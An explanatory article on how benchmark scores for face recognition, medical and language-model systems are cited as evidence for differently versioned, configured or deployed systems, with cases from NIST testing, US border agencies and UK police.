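# When the Best Benchmark Scores Are Cited for Other AI Systems

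## What a test score describes and what gets deployed

People who buy or approve an artificial intelligence system usually cite a test result. That result applies to one release of one system, run with particular settings on particular data. People often use it as evidence about a different system, such as a cheaper model, an older release, a rival's product, or sometimes a system nobody has tested. A result used this way is called proxy evidence.

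Essex Police relied on proxy evidence in its plans for live facial recognition, which compares faces on a street camera with a list of wanted people. The force said its system would report a match only at a similarity score of 0.6 or above, because at that level false identifications are spread evenly across demographic groups. As Computer Weekly reported, the 0.6 figure came from tests by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, on software from the Japanese firm NEC, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. Essex uses software from an Israeli firm, Corsight. Each developer chooses its own similarity scale, so a score of 0.6 may not mean the same thing in both firms' software.

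A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper on what conclusions such scores can support, compares a benchmark to an intelligence test, with models as the test takers and data as the test items. The standard inference from a score is that the model should make errors at about the same rate on new cases drawn at random from the same source as the test cases. This inference does not extend to other models or to cases from other sources.

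A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their scores on a common test. A version is one fixed release of an algorithm or model, and two versions under the same product name can perform very differently. A configuration is the settings a system runs with, including its instructions, the tools it can use and its threshold (the similarity or risk score above which it reports a match or raises an alert). For a language model, the settings also include reasoning effort, which controls how much computation the model uses before it answers. The deployed system is the exact product in use, including its model version, settings, surrounding software, hardware and the people operating it, and a leaderboard entry covers only some of these.

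### What the numbers measure

Face recognition has two uses. Verification compares one photograph with another, as at a passport gate, while identification searches a database for one face.

The usual measure of false alarms in verification is the false match rate (FMR), the share of one-to-one comparisons between different people that the system wrongly calls a match. A system that reports ten matches among a million pairs of different people has an FMR of 0.001%. A system that never reported a match would have an FMR of zero, so testers hold the FMR at a chosen level and count the pairs from the same person that the system misses. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) holds it at one in 100,000 or one in a million, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*.

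Identification is measured with two other rates. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for a person who is in the database that return that person. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for a person who is not in the database that return someone anyway. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives measured values for both. With a watchlist of 18,000 images and a threshold of 55 on Corsight's scale, the TPIR was 89%, so 89 of 100 passes by people on the list would raise the right alert. The FPIR was about 1 in 5,700, so if 57,000 people who are not on the list walk past, about ten set off a false alert.

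With a watchlist of 1,800, the ten false alerts fall to one, because each passer-by is compared with a tenth as many faces. The laboratory ran its tests against some 180,000 images and scaled the results down, using the rule that false alerts, when rare, grow in proportion to the size of the list. An FPIR is therefore close to meaningless without its threshold and watchlist size.

Medical researchers report sensitivity, the share of ill patients a test flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it doesn't flag. Suppose a program reads scans from 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill. It flags 90 of the ill patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and half of its alarms are false. If both rates stay the same at a clinic where 10 patients in 1,000 are ill, the program will raise 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones for every 1,000 patients.

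Unlike those two figures, the AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, and random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Suppose two ill patients have risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy ones have 0.5 and 0.1. The ill patient scores higher in three of the four ill-healthy pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. With the threshold at 0.6, the model misses one ill patient and flags nobody healthy. At 0.3, it catches both ill patients but also flags a healthy one. A hospital that knows only the AUC does not know which of these results it will get.

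For language models, the simplest measure is the pass rate. A model that solves 120 of 200 tasks has a pass rate of 60%. Testers sometimes allow several attempts and count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. They call this measure pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the same model has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@5 of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore tells evaluators to document how they combined the attempts. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

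Head-to-head ratings work differently. On Arena, a public leaderboard, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the code behind the site's rankings, turns the votes into ratings with a Bradley-Terry model, a formula that predicts the winner of a contest from the difference between two ratings. On the scale that such rankings borrow from chess, the chance that A beats B is

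1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400)).

A rating measures how often voters preferred a model to the others on the site, on the questions those voters asked. A 100-point lead gives a model about a 64% chance of winning a vote, and a 20-point lead about 53%. Adding 50 points to every model's rating would change none of these predictions, so a rating does not indicate how often a model is right.

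### Who does the testing

NIST is the central tester of face recognition. It called its programme the Face Recognition Vendor Test until 2023, when it divided the programme in two and named the part that covers recognition the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (Biometric Update, *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms?*). Developers volunteer their software. According to *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), NIST runs each submission on its own Linux computers, does not allow the software to contact any server or adapt to the test data, and publishes error rates for whole datasets and for particular groups and image types. NIST expects developers to separate the core algorithm from the product they sell around it.

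NIST measures performance and publishes the results but does not certify products, so a vendor that calls its software "NIST-approved" is wrong. Under NIST's participation agreement, a company that uses its results must include NIST's statement that they "do not constitute an endorsement" of any system, product, service or company. The disclaimer in *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2020) adds that naming a product does not imply that it is the best available for the purpose.

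The US Department of Homeland Security tests complete systems, including cameras, on volunteers at a site in Maryland. The public depends largely on vendors and their customers for results from real deployments, and the Bipartisan Policy Center notes that they often keep those results private.

Makers of medical devices produce most of the evidence about their own products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires sellers to present evidence that a device is reasonably safe and effective for a particular use. Under one route, 510(k) clearance, the seller argues that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA has no authority to run a rating system for devices, so a hospital cannot look up an official ranking of, for example, programs that read chest X-rays.

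Many organisations test language models, and they follow few fixed rules. Laboratories publish scores for their own models, outside evaluators run separate tests, and leaderboards such as Arena collect votes from users. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, according to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Official guidance is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 for developers, deployers and third-party evaluators. NIST has also announced a programme that will test models on data their developers have not seen. This is closer to how it tests face recognition, but the first three tasks cover only image analysis.

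### The argument and where it can break

Whoever cites proxy evidence is making an argument, usually without writing it out:

1. System X scored *s* on test T.
2. System Y resembles X in what matters.
3. So Y will do about as well in use.

A test score can be accurate and the conclusion drawn from it still false, because the conclusion also depends on the intended use resembling the test. People seldom support that claim of resemblance because a shared term seems to settle it. The police force and the laboratory both refer to "live facial recognition", and the hospital and the journal article both refer to "the model". But as Reynolds (2026) writes, "Product names and version families don't establish continuity." *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* proposes a remedy that is tedious but hard to fault, which is to record the exact system, the rule that selects the cases, the operating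 conditions, the outcome and the period for both the test and the intended use, then compare the two records line by line. Each difference then requires evidence that it is harmless.

The system tested and the system deployed can be different products or versions. They can also differ in their settings, the hardware and software that serve them, and the conditions of use.

The plainest failure is when the evidence comes from a different product than the one deployed, and Essex's threshold is an example. This can also happen when a force changes its software but keeps using the same document. *Equality impact assessment* (Mason, 2025), a running document on live facial recognition from the Norfolk police, has a version-table entry for January 2026 that reads "Change of software from Corsight to NeoFace". The document kept its title, but any accuracy evidence in it about Corsight stopped describing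 the force's own system that month.

A change of version is harder to notice because the product name stays the same. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), each developer can submit a new algorithm as often as every four months. Essex Police (2026) listed supplier-provided NIST results for Corsight from July 2022 among its evidence. Between those dates, a developer could have submitted ten newer algorithms. The age of a result doesn't prove that the software has changed, but it is a good reason to ask whether it has. Grother and colleagues also warn that an old algorithm may outperform its successors and yet be missing from NIST's main results pages, which list only the latest two.

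Even when the product and version match, different settings can make the deployed system perform differently from the tested one. The model in the four-patient example above has a sensitivity of 50% or 100%, depending on where the hospital sets the threshold. With language models, more reasoning effort generally improves results but costs more, so a laboratory has a reason to raise it for a benchmark and a customer has a reason to lower it.

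Performance also depends on what the system runs on. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cautions that different providers may serve the same language model "with materially different capabilities". For example, one provider may allow shorter inputs, and another may store the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory (quantisation). When the Department of Homeland Security tested combinations of face recognition cameras and algorithms on small groups of people in 2022, it attributed about 97% of the errors to the cameras and 3% to the algorithms. NIST's results come from stored images, so they don't show how the camera a customer buys will affect accuracy.

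Even when the deployed system is identical to the tested one in every part, the conditions of use can differ. The National Physical Laboratory ran one algorithm at one threshold on video from several London deployments, and the true positive identification rate (TPIR) ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another in Piccadilly Circus. Conditions of use also include the people who act on the output, since one officer may simply trust an alert that another would check carefully.

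Testing each part separately does not always close these gaps. Reynolds gives an invented example about legal research. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the tester supplies the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a research tool. Both findings are true, but the reviewed drafts can still be defective. If the tool fails to find a controlling case on 20% of requests, one final memo in five is defective. The benchmark did not involve searching and the lawyers checked only the citations in front of them, so neither result reflects these omissions, and multiplying the two percentages would hide them.

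People can also make the opposite error and cite a weak system's failure as evidence against a whole technology. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and found that the typical paper tested a model well behind the best one publicly available at the time. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general. They did not rerun the studies, and they acknowledge that a stronger model might have failed in the same way. They object to the failure to limit the conclusions to the systems tested. In their hypothetical case, researchers give a clinical task to GPT-4o mini, a small model, with no reasoning mode, tools or web search, and a newspaper reports that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis".

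## Citing the best entrant as evidence about a whole technology

Gringras and Salahshoor objected to papers that judge AI in general by a weak model. People also judge a technology by its best entrant. Face recognition is a good field for studying this habit, because NIST tests hundreds of algorithms side by side and publishes the results.

IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which sells face recognition to governments, announced in August that its algorithm had come first in most parts of NIST's latest identification test, including every type of mugshot search. The largest of these searches used a database of 12 million people. The company added that its errors on visa and border photographs were more than 40% lower than with its 2025 entry. It gave no error rates, so a buyer can't tell from the announcement how often the algorithm fails. The announcement also provides no evidence in favour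 of rival products, which ranked lower in most parts of the test.

A result for a few named algorithms becomes a claim about face recognition as a whole when somebody repeats it without the names. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, wrote that "the most accurate technologies" had shown undetectable differences between demographic groups, and that this called into question "claims of inherent bias". It added that key US government programmes were using the most accurate technologies. The argument depends on that last statement, because a result for the best algorithms is not evidence about a programme that runs a different one. US border officials, for instance, cited NIST's result for an algorithm from NEC.

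### NIST's 2019 demographic study

Both sides of the argument about bias rely on *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study NIST published in December 2019. It ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. These came from four US government collections: mugshots, portraits of applicants for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures of travellers at the border. The first three collections mostly meet official portrait standards, but the border pictures don't, because staff have little time to take them and limited control over the surroundings.

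The mugshots had race labels, but for the other collections NIST had only the country of birth, so it used 24 countries with little long-distance immigration, where birthplace is a reasonable stand-in for race. For each algorithm, NIST counted every group's errors at the same threshold, because most deployed systems apply one threshold to everyone. Most academic studies compare misses at equal false positive rates, which hides any difference in false positives.

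False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10, and in some cases by more than 100. In the immigration portraits, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China, however, had low rates for East Asian faces. Most algorithms falsely matched women two to five times as often as men. False negative rates varied much less, usually by a factor of less than three.

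For some highly accurate identification algorithms, however, NIST could not detect any difference between groups in false positives. Grother and colleagues named IDEMIA and NEC-3, which was by many measures the most accurate algorithm they had tested. They also listed Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks as developers of algorithms with stable false positive rates. An identification algorithm can use a whole database of faces to reduce such differences, while a verification algorithm has only two photographs.

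"Undetectable" means the test found no difference, which is weaker than showing that none exists. The finding also covers only the photographs NIST used, which included no surveillance video or pictures from the internet. The algorithms were prototypes, which the developers did not necessarily sell as finished products.

### Arguing from the best and arguing from the rest

A month later the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, argued that face recognition should be judged by its best algorithms. ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong* accused journalists and activists of treating the faults of many algorithms as faults of the technology as a whole. One of its examples was a Telegraph headline about "racist and sexist" cameras.

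ITIF started with the 20 identification algorithms with the lowest miss rates in an earlier NIST test, and found results by race and sex for ten of them. For verification, it took the top 20 on NIST's leaderboard on 6 January 2020 and found usable data for 17. This selection was fair because ITIF picked the algorithms for their overall accuracy, which did not guarantee a good result on differences between groups.

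The 17 verification algorithms had low miss rates, with none missing more than 0.49% of Black women or 0.85% of white men. Their false positives are less reassuring. At thresholds that gave white men a false match rate (FMR) of 0.01%, more than half of the 17 had rates of 0.03% or lower for Black men, Asian men and white women. Even 0.03% is three times the rate for white men, and as many as eight of the 17 exceeded it for at least one of these groups.

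ITIF had already argued that a large ratio between two tiny rates may matter little. An algorithm from the firm Camvi falsely matched American Indian women 13 times as often as white men, but still only slightly more than once in 10,000 comparisons. This argument is reasonable for verification but weaker for identification, where false alarms grow with the size of the database. In *Face Recognition*, slides from a June talk, Grother (2026) describes a casino that checks 10,000 visitors a day against a list of 500 known cheats. With a false match rate of one in a million, the casino gets about five false alarms a day. At 13 times that rate, it would get 65.

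ITIF also overstated what NIST found about identification. Its summary attributes undetectable differences to "the most accurate identification algorithms", but NIST reported them for only some of those algorithms. Of the six developers NIST named, only NEC appears among ITIF's ten algorithms. By ITIF's own account, at least six of the ten had a higher false positive rate for Black men than for white men at one threshold and a lower rate at another, so they did treat the groups differently.

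Critics of face recognition cited the other entrants. Privacy SOS, a civil-liberties site, stressed that most of the algorithms performed worse on Black, Asian and Native American faces. ITIF conceded much of this, writing that most algorithms generally did better on men and on people with lighter skin. Some earlier critics had relied on tests of a different technology. Two well-known studies had found that software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph did badly on Black women. Grother and colleagues pointed out that both studies were widely cited against face recognition, though neither tested it.

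If even one algorithm searches a large database with no detectable difference between groups, large differences are avoidable in face recognition, at least with photographs of that quality. A legislator who believes that no developer could meet a strict limit on such differences should take this result seriously. But it does not show that any particular police force or airport has bought such an algorithm. ITIF wrote that the most accurate algorithms "should be the only algorithms used in government systems", which is a recommendation to buyers, not a description of what they had bought.

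Because most algorithms have sizeable differences between groups, a buyer who picks from NIST's list without looking at the results by group will probably get one that does. These results don't show how often the public encounters such an algorithm, because NIST counts algorithms, not customers, and lets anyone submit software, including small research groups with nothing to sell. If 150 of 189 algorithms had large differences but the other 39 ran 90% of the world's searches, only 10% of searches would use an algorithm with the fault. It is just as possible that the 150 run most searches, and NIST's data cannot settle which is closer to the truth.

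Grother and colleagues declined to average across algorithms. They compared such an average to the mean of the temperatures in Montreal and Miami, and warned that statements summing up all of face recognition "will not always be correct". Since most operators run a single algorithm, Grother and colleagues advised each system owner "to know their algorithm". Public test results can help with this, but the researchers recommended that owners also measure their algorithm on their own images, perhaps with the help of a testing laboratory.

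Grother repeated this advice in June 2026 and told operators to avoid algorithms whose false positive rates vary between groups. An owner can start with NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page that lists each algorithm's best and worst FMR for any group. The owner still has to check what kind of algorithm the figures describe, because the tables cover verification. NIST cautions that some identification algorithms do more than repeat one-to-one comparisons, so their differences between groups need a separate test.

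### How far apart the entrants are

The leading algorithms are weaker evidence about the technology because the others don't perform nearly as well. NIST's identification report of September 2019 covered 203 prototypes from 51 companies and one university. Grother and colleagues found that miss rates in any one kind of search ranged from a few tenths of one percent to more than 50%.

Two algorithms from the same company can also differ greatly in accuracy. NEC submitted NEC-0 in June 2018 and NEC-2 that October. NEC-0 was much faster at preparing templates, the numerical summaries of faces that an algorithm compares, but according to NIST it missed twenty times as many people. The ratio depends on the search. When the database held one recent photograph of each of 12 million people, NEC-0 failed to rank the right person first in 3.20% of searches and NEC-2 in 0.31%, a tenfold difference.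 A customer who wants quick searches on cheap hardware has a reason to choose the faster algorithm, and NEC's top result in the NIST test would be poor evidence of the accuracy that customer would get.

The choice of algorithm changes a forecast just as much. ITIF estimated how the best software might have performed for San Diego police, who searched a mugshot database 25,102 times in 2018. It assumed, for simplicity, that everyone they searched for was in the database. Using NEC-2's miss rate of 0.12% from a test with 3 million people, it calculated about 30 failures. The rates from the test with 12 million people would give about 78 failures for NEC-2 and about 800 for NEC-0. ITIF presented its figure as a scenario for the best algorithms and did not identify the software that San Diego used. The figure is therefore a forecast for software the city might buy, but a reader could easily mistake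 it for an estimate of how often the city's existing system failed.

There is also no single best algorithm. NIST compared eight leading algorithms, counting a miss whenever a search failed to rank the right person first. NEC-3 tied for the lowest miss rate on mugshots (0.3%) but had the highest on "wild" images, meaning news and amateur photographs (8.8%). The ranking can also change with how people use the results. For an investigator who looks only at the first candidate, NEC-2 missed fewer people than Microsoft-5 (0.14% against 0.25%, with several photographs of many people in the database). For one who looks through fifty candidates, Microsoft-5 missed fewer (0.06% against 0.09%).

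Error rates still vary widely between algorithms in newer results, although companies tend to announce their ranks without their error rates. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* covers the March 2026 verification results, for which developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms. Iris ID, a newcomer, got its best rank, 112th, on border photographs. It failed to match 1.08% of pairs from the same person in that category, at a false match rate of one in a million. If NIST ranked the whole field there, about two-thirds of the algorithms did worse, so the median miss rate was above 1.08%.

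ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that in July 2024 a leading identification algorithm, from NEC, missed 0.15% of people at a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of one in 1,000. IDEMIA has since announced that it placed first in August 2026, but did not give a rate. At the other end of the field, ITIF found that some verification algorithms in the 2019 study missed as many as 99% of true pairs. These figures come from different tests, so their ratios would not be meaningful, but they clearly show that accuracy varies widely across the field.

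In his June talk, Grother asked whether face recognition is "a solved problem". He answered that a search will succeed 100% of the time if the operator uses "a recent leading" algorithm, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and the image quality is adequate. He showed two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly, while two from 2014, by NEC and Cogent, failed.

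Differences between groups also persist. *Session 1 — Benchmarking and Evaluation* (Liguori, 2026), a summary of the talk, reports error rates ranging from about 1 in 16,000 in one group to about 1 in 72 in another.

### Why the best of many looks so good

Some of the distance between the leader and the typical entrant is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the error rates in a test have a median of 1%, and that their logarithms (base 10) follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. About two-thirds of the entrants then have error rates between 0.32% and 3.2%. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution falls, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations from the middle. Here that is 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 powers of ten, so the expected best error rate is

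1% × 10^(−1.25) ≈ 0.06%.

This is about 18 times better than the median. By the same calculation, the worst entrant would have an error rate of about 18%.

The expected best rate also falls as the number of entrants grows, from about 0.17% with 10 entrants to about 0.04% with 200. The median is 1% in all three cases. A testing body that attracts more developers will therefore report a better "state of the art" even if no individual algorithm has improved, but a buyer who picks at random gains nothing.

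Real fields are less regular than this model, partly because a few entrants fail almost completely. Still, if the March 2026 field had the assumed spread and about 350 ranked entrants, a miss rate of 1.08% in 112th place would put the median miss rate near 1.9%.

A developer can benefit from the same arithmetic by entering more than once. NIST allowed each developer up to seven algorithms in its 2018 identification test and published results for them, so readers could see the weaker ones. The effect is harder to spot when a company tests many variants privately and reveals only the best one, as some have done on chatbot leaderboards.

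Luck is a separate matter. A measured score combines an algorithm's true performance with noise, such as the accident of which photographs the testers happened to use. The entrant in first place is likely to be good, and it is also more likely than the others to have had favourable noise. Statisticians correct for this with a shrinkage factor:

shrinkage factor = true variance / (true variance + noise variance).

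True variance is how much the entrants really differ, and noise variance is how much their scores would change if the testers repeated the test with fresh data. When true scores and noise are both roughly normal, the best estimate of an entrant's true score is the average score plus a fraction of the entrant's measured lead over that average. The fraction is the true variance divided by the sum of the two variances. It is 1 if the whole lead is real and 0 if the lead is all luck.

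In the example above, the measured scores have a variance of 0.5² = 0.25 on the logarithmic scale. If 0.20 of this is true variance and 0.05 is noise, the factor is 0.20/0.25 = 0.8, and the leader's measured advantage shrinks from 1.25 powers of ten to 1.0. Its true error rate is then probably near 0.1%, which is 10 times lower than the median instead of 18 times.

NIST's largest tests have much less noise than this. The lowest miss rate in its September 2019 report was 0.038%, or 58 misses in 154,549 searches. Random counts vary by roughly their square root, so a fresh set of searches would typically change the count by about eight in either direction. Given the spread assumed here, the shrinkage factor is about 0.99, so luck in the choice of photographs explains almost none of the leader's advantage over the typical entrant.

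Faulty data can make the leader look worse than it is. NIST found that some "misses" came from pictures that showed no face or from clerical errors about who was in them. When it removed the cases it knew of, along with profile views, NEC-2's miss rate fell from 0.31% to 0.13% and Microsoft-5's fell from 0.52% to 0.37%. Microsoft-5 missed about 1.7 times as many people as NEC-2 before the correction and about 2.8 times as many after it, so the faulty data hid part of NEC's lead.

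In a small test, a good algorithm can appear perfect by chance. An algorithm with a true miss rate of 0.06% has about a 55% chance of completing 1,000 searches without a miss, so a customer that ran a trial of that size could easily report perfect accuracy. If the trial included several good products, more than one might appear perfect.

Luck also matters more when a buyer compares the leaders with one another. They differ much less from one another than from the rest of the field, so the variance in their true scores is smaller, while the noise stays the same. If the true variance equals the noise variance, a buyer should expect half of the winner's lead over the leading group's average to disappear in a repeat of the test.

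## Citing a test of one version while running another

A buyer can choose the supplier of a leading algorithm and still run an older version from that supplier. In early 2020, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which checks people entering and leaving the country, cited NIST's high ranking of an NEC algorithm while running an earlier NEC version.

At airports, CBP photographs travellers and compares each picture with a gallery of passport and visa photographs of the people it expects on the flight. By February 2020, 43.7 million people had gone through its face recognition checks at airports, seaports and land crossings.

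### The hearing on NEC-3

On 6 February 2020, seven weeks after NIST published its demographic study, the House Committee on Homeland Security questioned officials about these checks. The transcript is titled *About Face* (2020).

John Wagner, a senior CBP official, stated in written evidence that the agency used an NEC algorithm that was one of the 189 in NIST's study. He added that "the NEC algorithm that NIST tested" ranked first or second in most categories. Most readers would assume that both sentences referred to the same algorithm. Wagner made a looser claim when he spoke to the committee, saying that CBP was confident in its results because its algorithm came "from one of the highest-performing vendors identified in the report".

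Mike Rogers, the committee's senior Republican, asked whether CBP was adopting NEC-3. Wagner replied that the agency was "using an earlier version of NEC right now", was testing NEC-3 and planned to switch to it in March. The chairman, Bennie Thompson, asked whether the version they were discussing was in operation, and Wagner confirmed that it was not. Wagner also called NEC-3 "the version that was tested", which seems to conflict with his written claim that CBP's algorithm was among the 189.

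These answers did not identify the earlier version. This is a serious omission because NIST had found a tenfold difference in miss rates between two algorithms that NEC submitted four months apart.

Rogers made the same inference in his prepared statement. He first wrote that NIST had found no detectable race or gender bias in the algorithm "being adopted" by the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent. A few lines later he wrote that the technology the department "uses" was not racially biased. But the algorithm being adopted was planned for March, and a different one was scanning travellers that day.

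Charles Romine, who ran the NIST laboratory responsible for the tests, said that vendors submit their algorithms as black boxes. NIST had "no independent way to verify" that CBP was running the same software, he said, so CBP and NEC would have to attest to it.

CBP did report that its own system matched 97% to 98% of travellers, but this counted only those with a usable photograph. Yvette Clarke, a Democrat on the committee, cited an operational test at airports in which the system captured usable images of only 80% of travellers, mostly because airlines went back to manual checks to speed up boarding. If the system matched 98% of those, it identified about 78% of all travellers.

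The match rate measures misses, but the largest group differences in NIST's study were in false positives. When a member asked how many false positives CBP had seen, Wagner said he was not aware of any, though there might be "a small handful". An agency usually learns of a false positive only if somebody checks the match, so his answer is weak evidence that they were rare.

The best argument for CBP is that its task was easier than NIST's. Wagner said that the agency compared each traveller with "a few thousand" photographs at most, while NIST's largest galleries held 12 million people. A gallery of 3,000 would produce about one four-thousandth as many false alerts, so an older NEC algorithm may well have been good enough for an airport gate. But to show this, CBP needed the older algorithm's error rate, not NEC-3's ranking.

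This argument does not apply at land crossings. Nextgov's *CBP Is Upgrading to a New Facial Recognition Algorithm in March* reports that CBP used a separate NEC algorithm for verification there, and that NIST had not tested that algorithm. Verification has no gallery to keep small, and NIST's finding of undetectable group differences did not cover verification.

CBP had by then signed an agreement with NIST for a test of its actual operation. CBP would provide its own data, and NIST would analyse how travellers' demographics and image quality affected matching, and recommend algorithms, thresholds and ways of building galleries. Nextgov reported that the agreement provided for continued testing. This was better than citing a ranking, because it covered the cameras and photographs as well as the algorithm. Switching to NEC-3 would also bring the airport system closer to the cited test, but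 would provide no evidence about the version that had already scanned millions of people.

### Mobile Fortify

CBP has since applied NEC's technology to a much harder task in Mobile Fortify, a phone app that immigration agents use to photograph people and look up who they are. The Department of Homeland Security first confirmed in January 2026 that the app relies on NEC, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*.

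The confirmation came in the department's inventory of its AI systems. DHS AI Explorer, an unofficial copy, includes the entry from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), whose agents began using the app in May 2025. According to the entry, CBP owns and operates the models, and ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate" them. ICE refers readers to CBP's entry for details. ICE's entry names NEC as the vendor, but a vendor's name is no better evidence now than it was when Wagner relied on it in 2020.

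The app draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). A single search may cover only part of them, but even 1% would be 12 million images, about as many faces as in NIST's largest test and thousands of times more than at an airport gate. Agents also take the photos on phones during encounters, without the fixed cameras and lighting that CBP credited for its airport results. CBP's match rate at the gate is therefore poor evidence about the app, even if both use the same NEC algorithm.

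In June 2026 Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues* described documents showing that the department had conditionally approved face recognition tools despite questions about whether the testing was adequate. That month the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* noted reports that ICE planned to give local police a related app, also built by CBP. Those officers would rely on models that ICE said it had not tested.

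### A test of the installed version

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned a test of the software version that police were running, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5. Officers use images from security cameras, phones and doorbells to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. They run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

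The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (October 2025) gives the results of the test, which used photographs of 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets. The photographs were custody-style portraits, phone pictures, camera snapshots and selfies. The laboratory searched for these people among about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The person was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent in 3,914.

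With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.91%. This near-perfect score leaves out false alarms. Without a threshold, the software returns its closest candidates even when the person is not in the database, so every such search produces a wrong face. The laboratory therefore also measured the true positive identification rate (TPIR) and the false positive identification rate (FPIR) at five thresholds:

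| Threshold | TPIR, everyone | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, white | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

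At 0.8, the FPIR for Black men was only 0.4%, so Black women account for most of the high rate among Black subjects. The FPIR was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over. At 0.9 there were no false positives, but the software missed about 13% of Black subjects, 9% of white subjects and 2% of Asian subjects.

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings. The rates at the 0.8 setting (9.9% and 0.1%) support this, but the ratio is imprecise. The white women's rate has a standard error about as large as the rate itself, so one or two more false positives could have halved the ratio. However, the gap between white subjects and the other two groups is far too large to be chance.

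A false positive in such a search harms somebody in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the picture. To estimate who these people would be, the laboratory weighted its searches to match the people police arrest. At a threshold of 0.7, Asian men were 27% of the wrong people ranked first, though they made up about 7% of arrests in the groups studied. White men were 29%, compared with 69% of arrests. The laboratory also found that the mix of people police search for can affect these shares more than the algorithm's bias does.

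Even a test of the exact version does not measure the error rates in police use. The laboratory's photographs were generally good, while police often search with worse ones. The real database is also about 100 times larger. If it had the same mix of faces, and false alerts grew in proportion to its size, the FPIR for white subjects at 0.8 would rise from 0.04% to about 4%. Under the same assumptions, most searches for Black and Asian subjects who were not in the database would return a wrong face. But the real mix is different. Judging by arrests, Black women appear in about 1% of the images, compared with a sixth in the test, which would keep their FPIR below this estimate.

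### Which threshold the police used

The laboratory compared false positives at a threshold of 0.8 because the differences between groups were visible there. It did not report which threshold the police used, and Wilding and Boffey found that the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council would not disclose it.

The Home Office stated that at the police setting the software returned the true match in "over 99%" of searches. The laboratory measured a true positive identification rate of 99.0% at a threshold of 0.8 and 99.5% at 0.75, so the police were probably using a threshold of 0.8 or lower. The Home Office also wrote that the software was more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". But at 0.8 and both lower thresholds, Black and Asian subjects had much higher false positive identification rates than white subjects, so those circumstances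 probably included ordinary police searches.

For a short time the police did use a higher threshold. Wilding and Boffey obtained documents showing that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The chiefs' council then ordered a threshold at which the bias was much smaller, but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained about getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

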